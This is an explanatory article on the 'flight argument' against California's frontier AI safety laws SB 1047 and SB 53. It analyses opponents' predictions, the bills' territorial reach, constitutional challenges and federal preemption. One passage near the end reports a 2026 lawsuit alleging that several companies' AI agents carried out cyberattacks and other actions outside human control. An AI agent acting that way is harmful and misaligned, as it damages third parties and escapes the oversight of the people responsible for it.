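# Would AI Developers Leave California? The Flight Argument Against the State's AI Safety Laws

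## The bills and the predictions that developers would leave

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 53, also by Wiener.

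Among other complaints, opponents of SB 1047 warned that the AI industry would leave California if the state regulated AI safety. The flight argument is the claim that a state safety law will make developers, staff or investment leave the state, or keep products out of it. The warning carried weight because California had many AI companies to lose. The state had 32 of Forbes's top 50 privately held AI companies, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024), a news release against the bill.

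### What SB 1047 would have required

The duties applied to a "covered model". Under the text that went to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. In June 2024 the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of that computing power, so Wiener's bill was aimed mainly at models that did not exist yet. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds by regulation, but the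 $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy of it. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model, and any copies or modified versions under its control. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, as well as other harms of comparable gravity. If an unreasonable risk of such a harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially.

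The standard throughout was reasonable care, as in ordinary negligence law. A developer had to do what a reasonable developer would have done, but did not have to guarantee safety. It also had to send the state attorney general an annual statement of compliance, report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them, and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The attorney general could sue for violations. For a first violation, the maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for any later one it was 30 percent. A developer whose model had just crossed the cost threshold therefore risked a fine of about $10 million, then $30 million. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. These fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage,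 theft or an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and court orders to stop a violation.

### The amendments of 2024 and the law of 2025

Most of the letters predicting that developers would leave attacked an earlier, harsher version of the bill than the one Newsom vetoed. The version that the Assembly committee received in June included a "limited duty exemption", which freed a developer from most of the duties if it determined before training that its model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that does not exist. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it. Its amendments also excluded modified copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty and required outside audits from 2028.

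Wiener made a larger set of changes on 15 August, which Nathan Calvin described in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury for false certifications and dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator. He limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, and he added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. He also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* judged that this change probably made the safety standard less rigorous but gave developers more legal certainty. Another edit, made between June and the final text, tightened the bill by moving the start of compulsory audits from 2028 up to 2026.

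SB 53, the 2025 law, kept the disclosure parts of SB 1047, the stricter bill that the 2024 predictions were about. The largest AI companies must publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*. The law also keeps SB 1047's protections for whistleblowers at the leading labs and its public computing cluster. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the shutdown capability and the compulsory audit. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the training-cost test with a revenue test, so the fullest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, regardless of the model's size.

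### Four predictions under one name

The best-known sentence in the dispute comes from Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose in Congress and was then the senior Democrat on the House science committee. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024, she wrote that there was "a real risk" that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters, notes that California Democrats in the House then used the sentence in a joint letter. OpenAI (2024) also quoted it on 21 August, in a letter signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The three letters therefore repeat one prediction, and none names a company that had announced such a plan. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, did not say that it would leave.

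Lofgren's sentence also joins two different events, a company moving its legal seat and a company withholding a product, and either can happen without the other. OpenAI also warned of people leaving, and the venture capital firms worried most about companies that did not exist yet. These are four separate claims, and a fact that settles one may have no bearing on another.

The fullest account of why a company would move its incorporation out of California came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z (2024), in a letter of 2 August by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He argued that the bill did not link its duties to California, because it did not require a developer to do business in the state or deal with Californians. Since courts presume that a state's law stops at its borders, he wrote, a developer could escape the duties by moving out. (Wiener held that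 the duties applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based.) As precedents, Ramaswamy noted that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (which he called HP) and Tesla had moved their headquarters to Texas, and that Apple had chosen North Carolina for a major new campus. But none of these moves is in itself a change of legal seat, and Apple's is not a departure. Testing the incorporation claim requires checking whether a new legal seat would change a company's duties under the law, and then whether corporate registers show that AI developers have changed theirs.

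OpenAI expected SB 1047 to lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Y Combinator, the start-up incubator, had already issued a letter on 21 June, signed by more than 140 founders. *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) quoted its warning that the bill could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* predicted that most start-ups "will simply have to relocate to more AI-friendly states or countries".

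Those who predicted this gave two reasons, the threat of prison and the required shutdown capability. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, noted in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would have to sign a certification under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. It called such threats "a surefire way to force developers to flee California". Ramaswamy argued that hackers could exploit the shutdown capability as easily as regulators could use it, and that developers would rather build outside the state than choose between a vulnerable model and a fine.

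Evidence of an exodus of staff would have to come from payrolls, job advertisements and the addresses of new offices. Ramaswamy himself reported that San Francisco and San Jose both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. Later job losses would therefore prove little unless they exceeded the existing trend.

The other half of Lofgren's sentence was about withholding products, and it was the only claim for which opponents could name recent cases. Lofgren cited Meta's decision in July 2024 not to release in Europe its advanced multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text. Ramaswamy also cited Meta, and added Apple, which had held back AI features in Europe. Availability is easy to observe by comparing what a company offers users in Los Angeles and Phoenix, and when. It is harder to establish the reason for a difference,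 because products arrive late in some places for reasons unrelated to law.

In the same letters, Lofgren also predicted that developers would stop releasing open-source models, whose weights (the trained numbers that make the model work) anyone may download. Meta, the largest American publisher of such models, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a letter reported in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. A retreat from open release may be a serious drawback of a safety law, but it is different from withholding models from California. If Meta stopped publishing weights, users in Texas would lose them along with users in California, and a company that kept publishing them could hardly keep them out of one state. Lofgren and her California colleague Anna Eshoo wrote in a joint letter (Lofgren and Eshoo,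 2024) that a modified model released in another state would reach Californians through the internet anyway.

Opponents also warned that new companies and investment might never come to California. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2024), a16z predicted a "chilling effect" on AI investment and expansion and on small-business entrepreneurship. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) argued that start-ups attract investors and talent, which leads to more start-ups, and that successful ones pay into the state budget when they go public. The worry is that the state could lose these benefits if fewer start-ups attracted less investment and talent. Google's letter, as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development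 and deployment". Meta's letter warned that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". Neither statement said that the company would leave.

The strongest prediction came from a study by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which the California Chamber of Commerce publicized on 21 August. It concluded that "substantial portions" of the state's AI-related industries would cease operations or move out. The Chamber's summary supports this by citing one AI-related sector that employed 111,259 people in California in 2023, at an average wage of $215,968, and generated about $1.86 billion in state income tax. These figures measure what the state would lose if the whole sector left, but don't estimate how much of it would leave.

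Another figure in the same release is more useful for checking the prediction later. Bay Area AI start-ups drew an estimated $27.4 billion of investment in 2023, or 52.6 percent of the world total, and researchers can track that share from year to year. This claim is still the hardest of the four to test. Nobody keeps a list of companies that would have started in San Francisco under a gentler law, so the best available evidence is a comparison of regions over time, which also reflects everything else that affects venture capital.

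### Which version each opponent had read

The date of a letter matters because the bill changed so much between June and late August. Before the final vote, legislators removed some of the provisions that were predicted to drive developers out.

| Opponent and date | Text addressed | Main complaint | In the final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress, undated | Wording from before the June committee amendments | Certifying before training that a model has no hazardous capability; perjury | Both gone |
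| Y Combinator founders, 21 June | June version | Perjury; vague wording | Perjury gone; "reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance" |
| Meta, June | June version | Standards that did not exist; duties on open-source providers | Developers had to "consider" outside guidance; duties on open models narrower but still there |
| Google, by 12 August | Before the August amendments | The general climate for development and deployment | No single provision at issue |
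| a16z, 2 August | Before the August amendments | No link to California; perjury; shutdown | Perjury gone; shutdown narrower; definition of "developer" still silent on location |
| Lofgren, 7 August | Before the August amendments | Liability for others' misuse of open models; "kill switches" | Both narrower |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Amended version | Pressure against open-source development | Still there |
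| OpenAI, 21 August | Amended version | State rather than federal regulation | Unchanged |

The Y Combinator founders warned that under the perjury clause developers could go "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in The Markup. Wiener disputed this, saying that perjury law punishes lies, not bad forecasts. Ramaswamy argued more carefully that an officer would have to swear to the size of harms that might never happen, and that a prosecutor could later ask why some dire possibility was missing from the list. The August amendments replaced the sworn certification with an ordinary statement of compliance and created no new crime, although existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied. The bill that the legislature passed therefore no longer contained the provision on which the Chamber of Progress had based its argument in the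 spring.

The shutdown clause changed more quietly. Since June the shutdown duty had covered modified copies only if the developer controlled them, but the definition also listed "a covered model" without that limit, and Ramaswamy objected to the gap. The final text reads "a covered model controlled by a developer", so the original developer did not have to be able to switch off a copy of an open model that someone else had downloaded and was running on their own machines. This only partly addressed Lofgren's fear that no entrepreneur would build on a model if its maker could "pull the plug at any time", because a start-up renting access to a model on the developer's servers would still have depended on a system that the developer could shut down.

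The amendments only partly addressed concerns about open-source liability. The final bill held a developer responsible for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled", where the June text had said "enabled", and it gave separate duties to a company that spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. The original developer still had to consider what others might do with the weights before publishing them. Lofgren and Eshoo credited Wiener with "great improvements" but opposed the bill because they still feared that much of California's open-source community would move to another jurisdiction.

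The amendments did not address other opponents' main objections. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged that the changes were made in good faith, but argued that the bill's basic fault was regulating the development of models instead of their misuse, which changing the penalties could not fix. OpenAI also had a broader objection. It wanted Congress to regulate frontier models, and it did not tie its prediction that developers would leave to any particular clause. On 21 August it quoted a warning that Lofgren had given two weeks earlier about a previous version of the bill, though she and Eshoo had by then renewed their opposition to the amended version.

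## Which developers the bills reached, wherever they are based

Wiener answered OpenAI's letter the day it was sent. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he said it would make no sense for companies to leave because SB 1047 applied to any company doing business in California. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported a slightly different version, in which Wiener called the predicted exodus a "tired argument" and said the bill covered businesses that offer services to Californians, even if they are headquartered elsewhere. Less than three weeks earlier, the venture capital firm a16z had argued that a developer could escape the bill by leaving California.

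They disagreed about what kind of rule SB 1047 was. An activity-based rule applies where an activity takes place, so a company can escape it by moving the activity. For example, a company can avoid a county's noise limit for data centers by building in the next county. A market-based rule applies to whoever serves a market. If a state bans the sale of toys with lead paint, a factory in Ohio or Vietnam can escape the ban only by giving up its customers in that state.

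A market-based safety law gives a developer some reason to withhold its products but, unlike an activity-based law, no reason to relocate. Wiener was describing a market-based rule. If he was right, developers would have gained no legal advantage from the reincorporations that Lofgren predicted.

### What the text of SB 1047 covered

The enrolled bill, the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor, defined a developer as a person who "performs the initial training of a covered model", either from scratch or by fine-tuning on a large enough scale. A "person" could be an individual, a company or any other nongovernmental organization. Neither definition mentions a place, and the phrase "doing business" appears nowhere in the enrolled bill. The version before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June had also defined developers by training alone.

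The duties also applied whether or not the developer trained, used or released the model in California. Some began before training. Others began before the developer released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation, so a lab that used a new model to write its own software would have triggered them even if it sold nothing.

The operative text referred to territory once, when it defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety "in the state". A cyberattack on a Nevada power plant that supplies Los Angeles could therefore have counted as a critical harm, but an attack on a small water system in Maine probably could not. The other critical harms had no such limit. When Wiener introduced the bill, he wrote in a release on the California State Senate website of holding developers accountable for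 severe harm to Californians, but the penalty clause in the final bill covered death or bodily harm to "another human", wherever that person lived.

Read literally, SB 1047 covered a company in Houston that trained its model in Texas and sold it only to Texans. Legislators very likely did not intend this. They had written a narrower rule before, in the state's 2018 privacy act, which applies to companies that do business in California. Wiener described SB 1047 as if it had a similar clause, but a16z was right that it did not.

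### What would have supplied the limit

Courts would have had to supply the limit themselves, and they have two separate doctrines for doing so.

Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), a company can normally be sued on any claim in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its principal place of business. In any other state, the claim has to arise from or relate to something the company deliberately did there, such as selling to residents. Online businesses meet this test fairly easily in California. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states allowed a Californian to sue Shopify, a Canadian company, in California over data it had taken from his phone during a purchase, even though Shopify offered the same service across the country.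 An AI company with paying subscribers in Los Angeles would struggle to keep a related lawsuit out of California.

But jurisdiction only settles whether the attorney general can bring the company to court, not whether the statute covers what the company did. On the second question, the presumption against extraterritorial reach supported Ramaswamy, a16z's lawyer. Under this presumption, California's courts apply a state statute to events outside the state only if its language, purpose or history shows that the legislature meant it to govern them. The state's Supreme Court applied the presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), a case about training instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona and worked in several states. It held that California's overtime law covered the days they worked in California, but it refused to apply the state's Unfair Competition Law to their overtime elsewhere,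 even though Oracle then had its headquarters in California and had decided there not to pay them overtime.

*Sullivan* helps a16z less than it might seem to, because the presumption depends on where the regulated conduct happens, not on where the company has its head office. A developer that reincorporated in Nevada but kept selling its model to Californians would still have been releasing it in California. For the duties that began at release, a court would probably have reached a conclusion close to Wiener's description.

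It is harder to say whether the duties that began before training applied to developers outside California. They governed conduct that could take place entirely in Texas, months before anyone in California could use the model. The attorney general could have argued that these duties existed to make the later release safe, and that the legislature's purpose was to protect the public from models that reach it. A closing clause telling courts to interpret the bill liberally would have helped that argument a little. The developer could have replied that the legislature could easily have written "before offering a model in California" and chose not to. Wiener's statements would not have settled the matter, because California courts give little weight to one legislator's account of what a bill means. No court had to decide the question, because Newsom vetoed the bill.

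### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Wiener left the gap open in SB 53. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, again without mentioning place. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and the third party can be anywhere. The closest language to "doing business" is in the whistleblower provisions, which let an employee seek a court order in any county where the violation occurred or where the person "resides or transacts business". That clause determines which California court can hear the case and does not limit who must obey the law.

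The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier AI law, does set a geographic limit. A separate section on scope confines it to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", as quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

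| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer covered | Whoever performs the initial training of a covered model | Whoever has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Largely as in SB 53 |
| Territorial limit | None on developers or releases | None on developers or releases | Development, deployment or operation at least partly in New York |
| Before training | Security, shutdown capability, safety protocol | No separate set of duties | No separate set of duties |
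| At release | Risk assessment and safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Transparency report | Transparency report |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |

The New York wording combines both kinds of rule. "Developed" is activity-based and "deployed" is market-based, and because "or" joins them, a company would have to stop doing both in New York to avoid the act. A lab in Manhattan that sold only to customers in New Jersey would still be covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the act as applying to developers who make their models available in New York, which would make it purely market-based. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* keeps all three verbs, which is closer to the statute.

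SB 53's text gives weaker support than RAISE's for covering developers based out of state, but this matters less because SB 53 imposes no duties before training. Such duties were the main part of SB 1047 that the presumption against extraterritorial reach would have threatened. A developer that sells to Californians deploys its model in California, and it must publish its transparency report when it does so.

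The duties that cover what a company does in-house could still raise the problem. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. If all that use takes place in Texas, the company could argue that California has no authority to require the summary.

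### Four companies

The cases below show how these rules differ, assuming the model in each is large enough for the laws to apply.

A developer that moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin but keeps selling subscriptions to Californians is still subject to SB 53's release duties, and would have been subject to SB 1047's, because it trained the model and still releases it in California. The attorney general could sue it in California over anything connected with those sales. If the developer is also incorporated outside California, moving does bring one benefit, because California's courts can then no longer hear claims against it that have no connection with the state. A dispute about a model that it used only inside its Austin office might be such a claim. That benefit mostly disappears if the engineers stay in San Francisco, because their work is conduct in California.

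The same company might instead split into a Texas firm that trains models and a California firm that sells them. SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard the corporate structure and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged that structure to purposely and unreasonably avoid liability, and if the arrangement would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. SB 53 has no such clause. It counts affiliates' revenue toward the $500 million threshold, so a large group cannot get its training firm under the threshold by keeping revenue in other companies, but it does not make the selling firm liable for the training firm's violations.

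The second company trains its models elsewhere and sells them in California. The chips can be in one state and the people running them in another, so "elsewhere" is ambiguous. OpenAI, for example, has its headquarters in San Francisco and uses a very large data center in Abilene, Texas. Both California bills define a developer by who trains the model, so an engineer who starts a training run from San Francisco can reasonably be said to be training the model there, wherever the chips are. Building data centers in Texas therefore does little to help a developer avoid either bill.

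If the engineers are in Texas as well, SB 1047's duties before training become doubtful, for the reasons above. How doubtful would have depended on which remedy the attorney general sought. Fines required harm or an imminent threat, so a case for fines would often have involved Californian victims or Californians at risk, which would have supplied a local connection. Court orders required neither harm nor a threat. A Texan developer would have had its best defense against an order, issued before it had released anything, to fix its safety protocol.

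SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether they meant to train one, and be able to shut down the resources they were using. This section had no territorial limit either, so as written it would have covered a Texas data center serving a Texas customer. SB 53 dropped these requirements.

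The third company does the reverse, keeping its researchers in San Francisco but selling nothing in California. The bill still covered this company because it trained a covered model, although Wiener's reply, read literally, would exclude it if "doing business" means selling to Californians. The training took place in California, so the presumption against extraterritorial reach did not exempt the company from the training duties. Withholding its product from Californians would have gained it very little. To escape SB 1047, a company that began in San Francisco would have had to move its training work and give up the California market, a far more expensive departure than any opponent described.

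SB 53 requires less of this company if it sells nothing anywhere. Without $500 million in revenue, it is not a large frontier developer, so it need not publish a safety framework. It also need not publish a transparency report until it deploys a model. It must still report critical safety incidents and follow the whistleblower rules, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If the company earns $500 million from customers in other states, the full duties apply, because the threshold counts all revenue, not just revenue from California.

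The fourth company is abroad and publishes model weights that anyone can download. Both bills cover it: SB 1047 applied to models that a developer made available for "foreseeably public" use, and SB 53 counts making a model available for copying or modification as deploying it. But the state would have great difficulty enforcing either. Posting a file that Californians can download along with everyone else is weak evidence that the company deliberately dealt with California. The evidence is stronger if the company also sells an app or paid access to Californians, as *Briskin* suggests, but the attorney general would still have to collect any fine. A company with no assets in the United States can ignore a California judgment, and foreign courts do not usually enforce another government's fines.

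New York's act arguably applies to a foreign model once someone in New York runs it, since the model is then "operating" there, but the same problems of jurisdiction and collection remain. Opponents fairly point out that the best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, whom a California law constrains less in practice than it does a competitor in Menlo Park. This is a weaker argument that American developers would relocate, because they could put themselves in the same position only by also giving up their American customers and assets.

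### The constitutional case against the laws' reach

While SB 53 was pending in 2025, a16z turned to another argument, suggesting in a blog post that some California bills could violate the dormant Commerce Clause. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, a press interview, described the post as vague. The dormant Commerce Clause is a limit on the states that courts have inferred from Congress's power under the US Constitution to regulate commerce between the states. It applies even where Congress has passed no law.

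The complaint that the laws reach too far can be combined with a16z's 2024 argument, although the two seem to conflict. The combined argument is that developers can escape a law that stops at California's border by leaving, and that a law reaching further is unconstitutional, so leaving will still work once a court has ruled so. This argument fails only if a state may regulate what companies sell within its borders even when doing so changes how they work elsewhere.

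The Supreme Court decided nearly that question in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in too little space. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so nearly all the farmers who would have to rebuild their barns were outside California. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state. All nine justices rejected that rule, and the Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' case by five votes to four.

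*Ross* supports safety laws that apply to developers because they sell in the state. If California may require Iowa farmers to change their barns as a condition of selling pork in the state, it can presumably require a Texas developer to publish a safety report as a condition of selling a model there. The dormant Commerce Clause mainly forbids states from favoring local companies over outsiders, and neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 does so. Their heaviest burden falls on companies headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area.

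Two legal arguments against the AI texts remain. The pork law applied to sales in California, and neither AI text has an equivalent phrase. In *Ross* the majority distinguished laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state, and the Houston developer with only Texan customers fits that description. The third company, the San Francisco lab, could make a related argument against a ban on releasing its model to Texans. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the federal appeals court for the western states struck down part of a California law that made sellers living in California pay artists a royalty even when the sale took place in another state. But the lab would have to overcome the fact that it trained the model, and perhaps runs it, in California.

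These objections would probably narrow the laws rather than void them entirely. Both texts have a severability clause, which lets a court strike down an invalid application and leave the others in force. California could no longer regulate the Houston developer, which it had no evident wish to do, but could still regulate everyone who sells to Californians. MultiState suggests that New York's territorial limit could help RAISE against such a challenge. A similar sentence could have helped SB 53 in the same way, and omitting it looks like an avoidable drafting error.

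The other legal challenge relies on the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A state law that treats everyone alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The justices split over this test in *Ross*. Five thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, voted against the producers anyway because she thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty.

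An AI developer might have a stronger argument about burden than the farmers did. A meat company can keep one set of barns for California, but a developer is unlikely to train a second frontier model for a single state, so a duty about training in effect applies nationwide. That would have been a serious argument against SB 1047. In response, California could point to the lives and property of its own residents, a stronger interest than the welfare of pigs in Iowa and one judges are more used to weighing. The argument is much weaker against SB 53, because its main burden is publishing and sending documents, and the legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily.

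### Federal preemption and the position in late 2026

Congress could end the dispute by passing a statute that displaces the state laws. Both California bills say they do not apply to the extent that federal law preempts them, which would be true under the Constitution even without the clause. SB 53 also allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard on incident reporting in place of the state's. OpenAI had asked for more, arguing to Newsom in 2025 that AI labs should have to follow only federal standards.

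Congress has so far not preempted state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes as aimed at limiting state AI regulation. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous, and asked for a legislative proposal to preempt state laws.

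The order did not itself cancel any state law, because a president cannot preempt state law by decree. Preemption takes an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to make. The task force needs a legal ground for each suit. One ground the order names is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, which was the issue in *Ross*. The order can still raise the cost of defending a law, and a state that depends on the broadband money might give in without a court ruling.

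In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the bill would displace state laws related to AI development. Its effect would depend heavily on what counts as development. The bill would affect a law like SB 1047 most, while a state might try to defend a requirement to publish a transparency report at release by arguing that it regulates deployment.

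A Senate draft in September was tougher on both the states and the developers. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and allow the federal government to block unsafe models. A developer hoping to escape regulation would be worse off under this draft than under SB 53, which has neither a duty of care nor a power to block a release. Moving to Texas would not exempt the developer from a federal law.

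Neither draft had become law by mid-November 2026. In a Cato Institute commentary, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londono (2026) observed that members of the incoming Congress wanted heavier regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Agreement on a federal standard could therefore take time.

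SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Hochul signed the final amendments to RAISE on 27 March, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). No federal lawsuit against SB 53 appears to have been filed so far, though one could have gone unreported. Courts do not seem to have tested how far the law's wording reaches.

A case about an older California statute may bring the first useful ruling. In November 2026 four advocacy groups prepared a suit for the San Francisco Superior Court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies' AI agents carried out cyberattacks and other actions outside human control. Several of the alleged targets were outside California,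 including a university library in New Mexico, a government health database in Australia and vote-count data in Georgia. The groups rely on the same Unfair Competition Law that the California Supreme Court refused to extend to out-of-state work in *Sullivan*, so the defendants have good reason to raise the presumption against extraterritorial reach. If they do, a court would have to decide where an AI company's conduct takes place when its staff are in one state and its model acts in another.

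## What it would take to move a company, its staff or new start-ups

A developer that left California but kept its customers there would still have to meet most of the requirements in either bill. Some developers might leave anyway, out of irritation or because their lawyers expected to win on the doubtful parts of SB 1047. How many would leave depends largely on the cost, and re-registering a company costs far less than moving its staff.

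### What each move costs and what it buys

A company can change its state of incorporation cheaply, with a vote of the board and shareholders, some filings and a law firm's help, and its staff don't have to relocate. The leading developers were already incorporated outside California. In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, were all registered in Delaware, as most large American companies are, because of its corporate law and specialist court. Lofgren warned that companies would incorporate elsewhere, but these four had done so years before Wiener drafted SB 1047, and Californian law still applied to them.

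Moving the headquarters also requires offices and some executives willing to live in another state. It may lower those executives' taxes, but the legal gain is limited to keeping unrelated claims out of California's courts. (OpenAI's reported talk of leaving in 2025 concerned its corporate restructuring, not a safety law.)

Developers routinely build their largest training clusters outside California, with or without a safety law, because power and land are cheaper elsewhere. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, built its main cluster in Memphis while many of its engineers worked in the Bay Area. Moving the hardware gives a developer almost no legal relief while the people running the work stay in California.

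Moving those people might have freed a developer from the duties SB 1047 would have imposed before training, but a developer would gain much less from the move under SB 53. It is also by far the most expensive of the four moves.

### Why the labs are in the Bay Area

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall observed that skilled workers go where many employers need their skill, and that employers go where there are many such workers. This makes it hard for either group to leave without the other. A researcher who dislikes a job at one San Francisco lab can find another a few miles away, and a lab that needs people who have trained large models can hire them from its neighbors.

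California law makes this exchange unusually easy. Many American employers use non-compete agreements, which bar departing staff from joining a rival for a time. With limited exceptions, Section 16600 of California's *Business and Professions Code* (2024) voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that computer workers changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Mobility was also high in California's other computer clusters, which is consistent with the law being part of the reason.

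California's ban on non-competes also makes it risky to transfer staff. If a lab ordered its researchers to move to Austin, rivals in San Francisco could hire those who preferred to stay. New contracts in Texas might not help much, because California's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* forbids employers to enforce a void non-compete even if the employee signed it and worked outside the state. A Texas court might still enforce the agreement, and some employers might value that ability to keep staff from joining rivals. But recruits would also know about the restriction, and could ask for more money or work elsewhere.

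Productivity is another reason to stay. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) used patent records to follow inventors who moved between American cities. Comparing each inventor's output before and after a move removes much of the bias from talented people choosing big clusters. The elasticity of patents with respect to cluster size was about 0.07, so an inventor in a cluster twice as large produces roughly 5 percent more patents a year. The Bay Area has about 3.3 times as many AI workers as Dallas. If the same elasticity held for them, a move to Dallas would reduce a researcher's output by about 8 percent. This estimate is rough because patents capture little of what AI labs do, but the loss would recur every year.

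Opponents can also cite Moretti's finding that after Kodak shrank, the productivity of other companies' inventors in Rochester, New York, fell by about a fifth relative to that of inventors in other cities. The departure of one very large employer can therefore give nearby companies less reason to stay. The Bay Area faces this risk because two San Francisco companies account for much of its AI industry's value. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) listed last known valuations of $965 billion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI.

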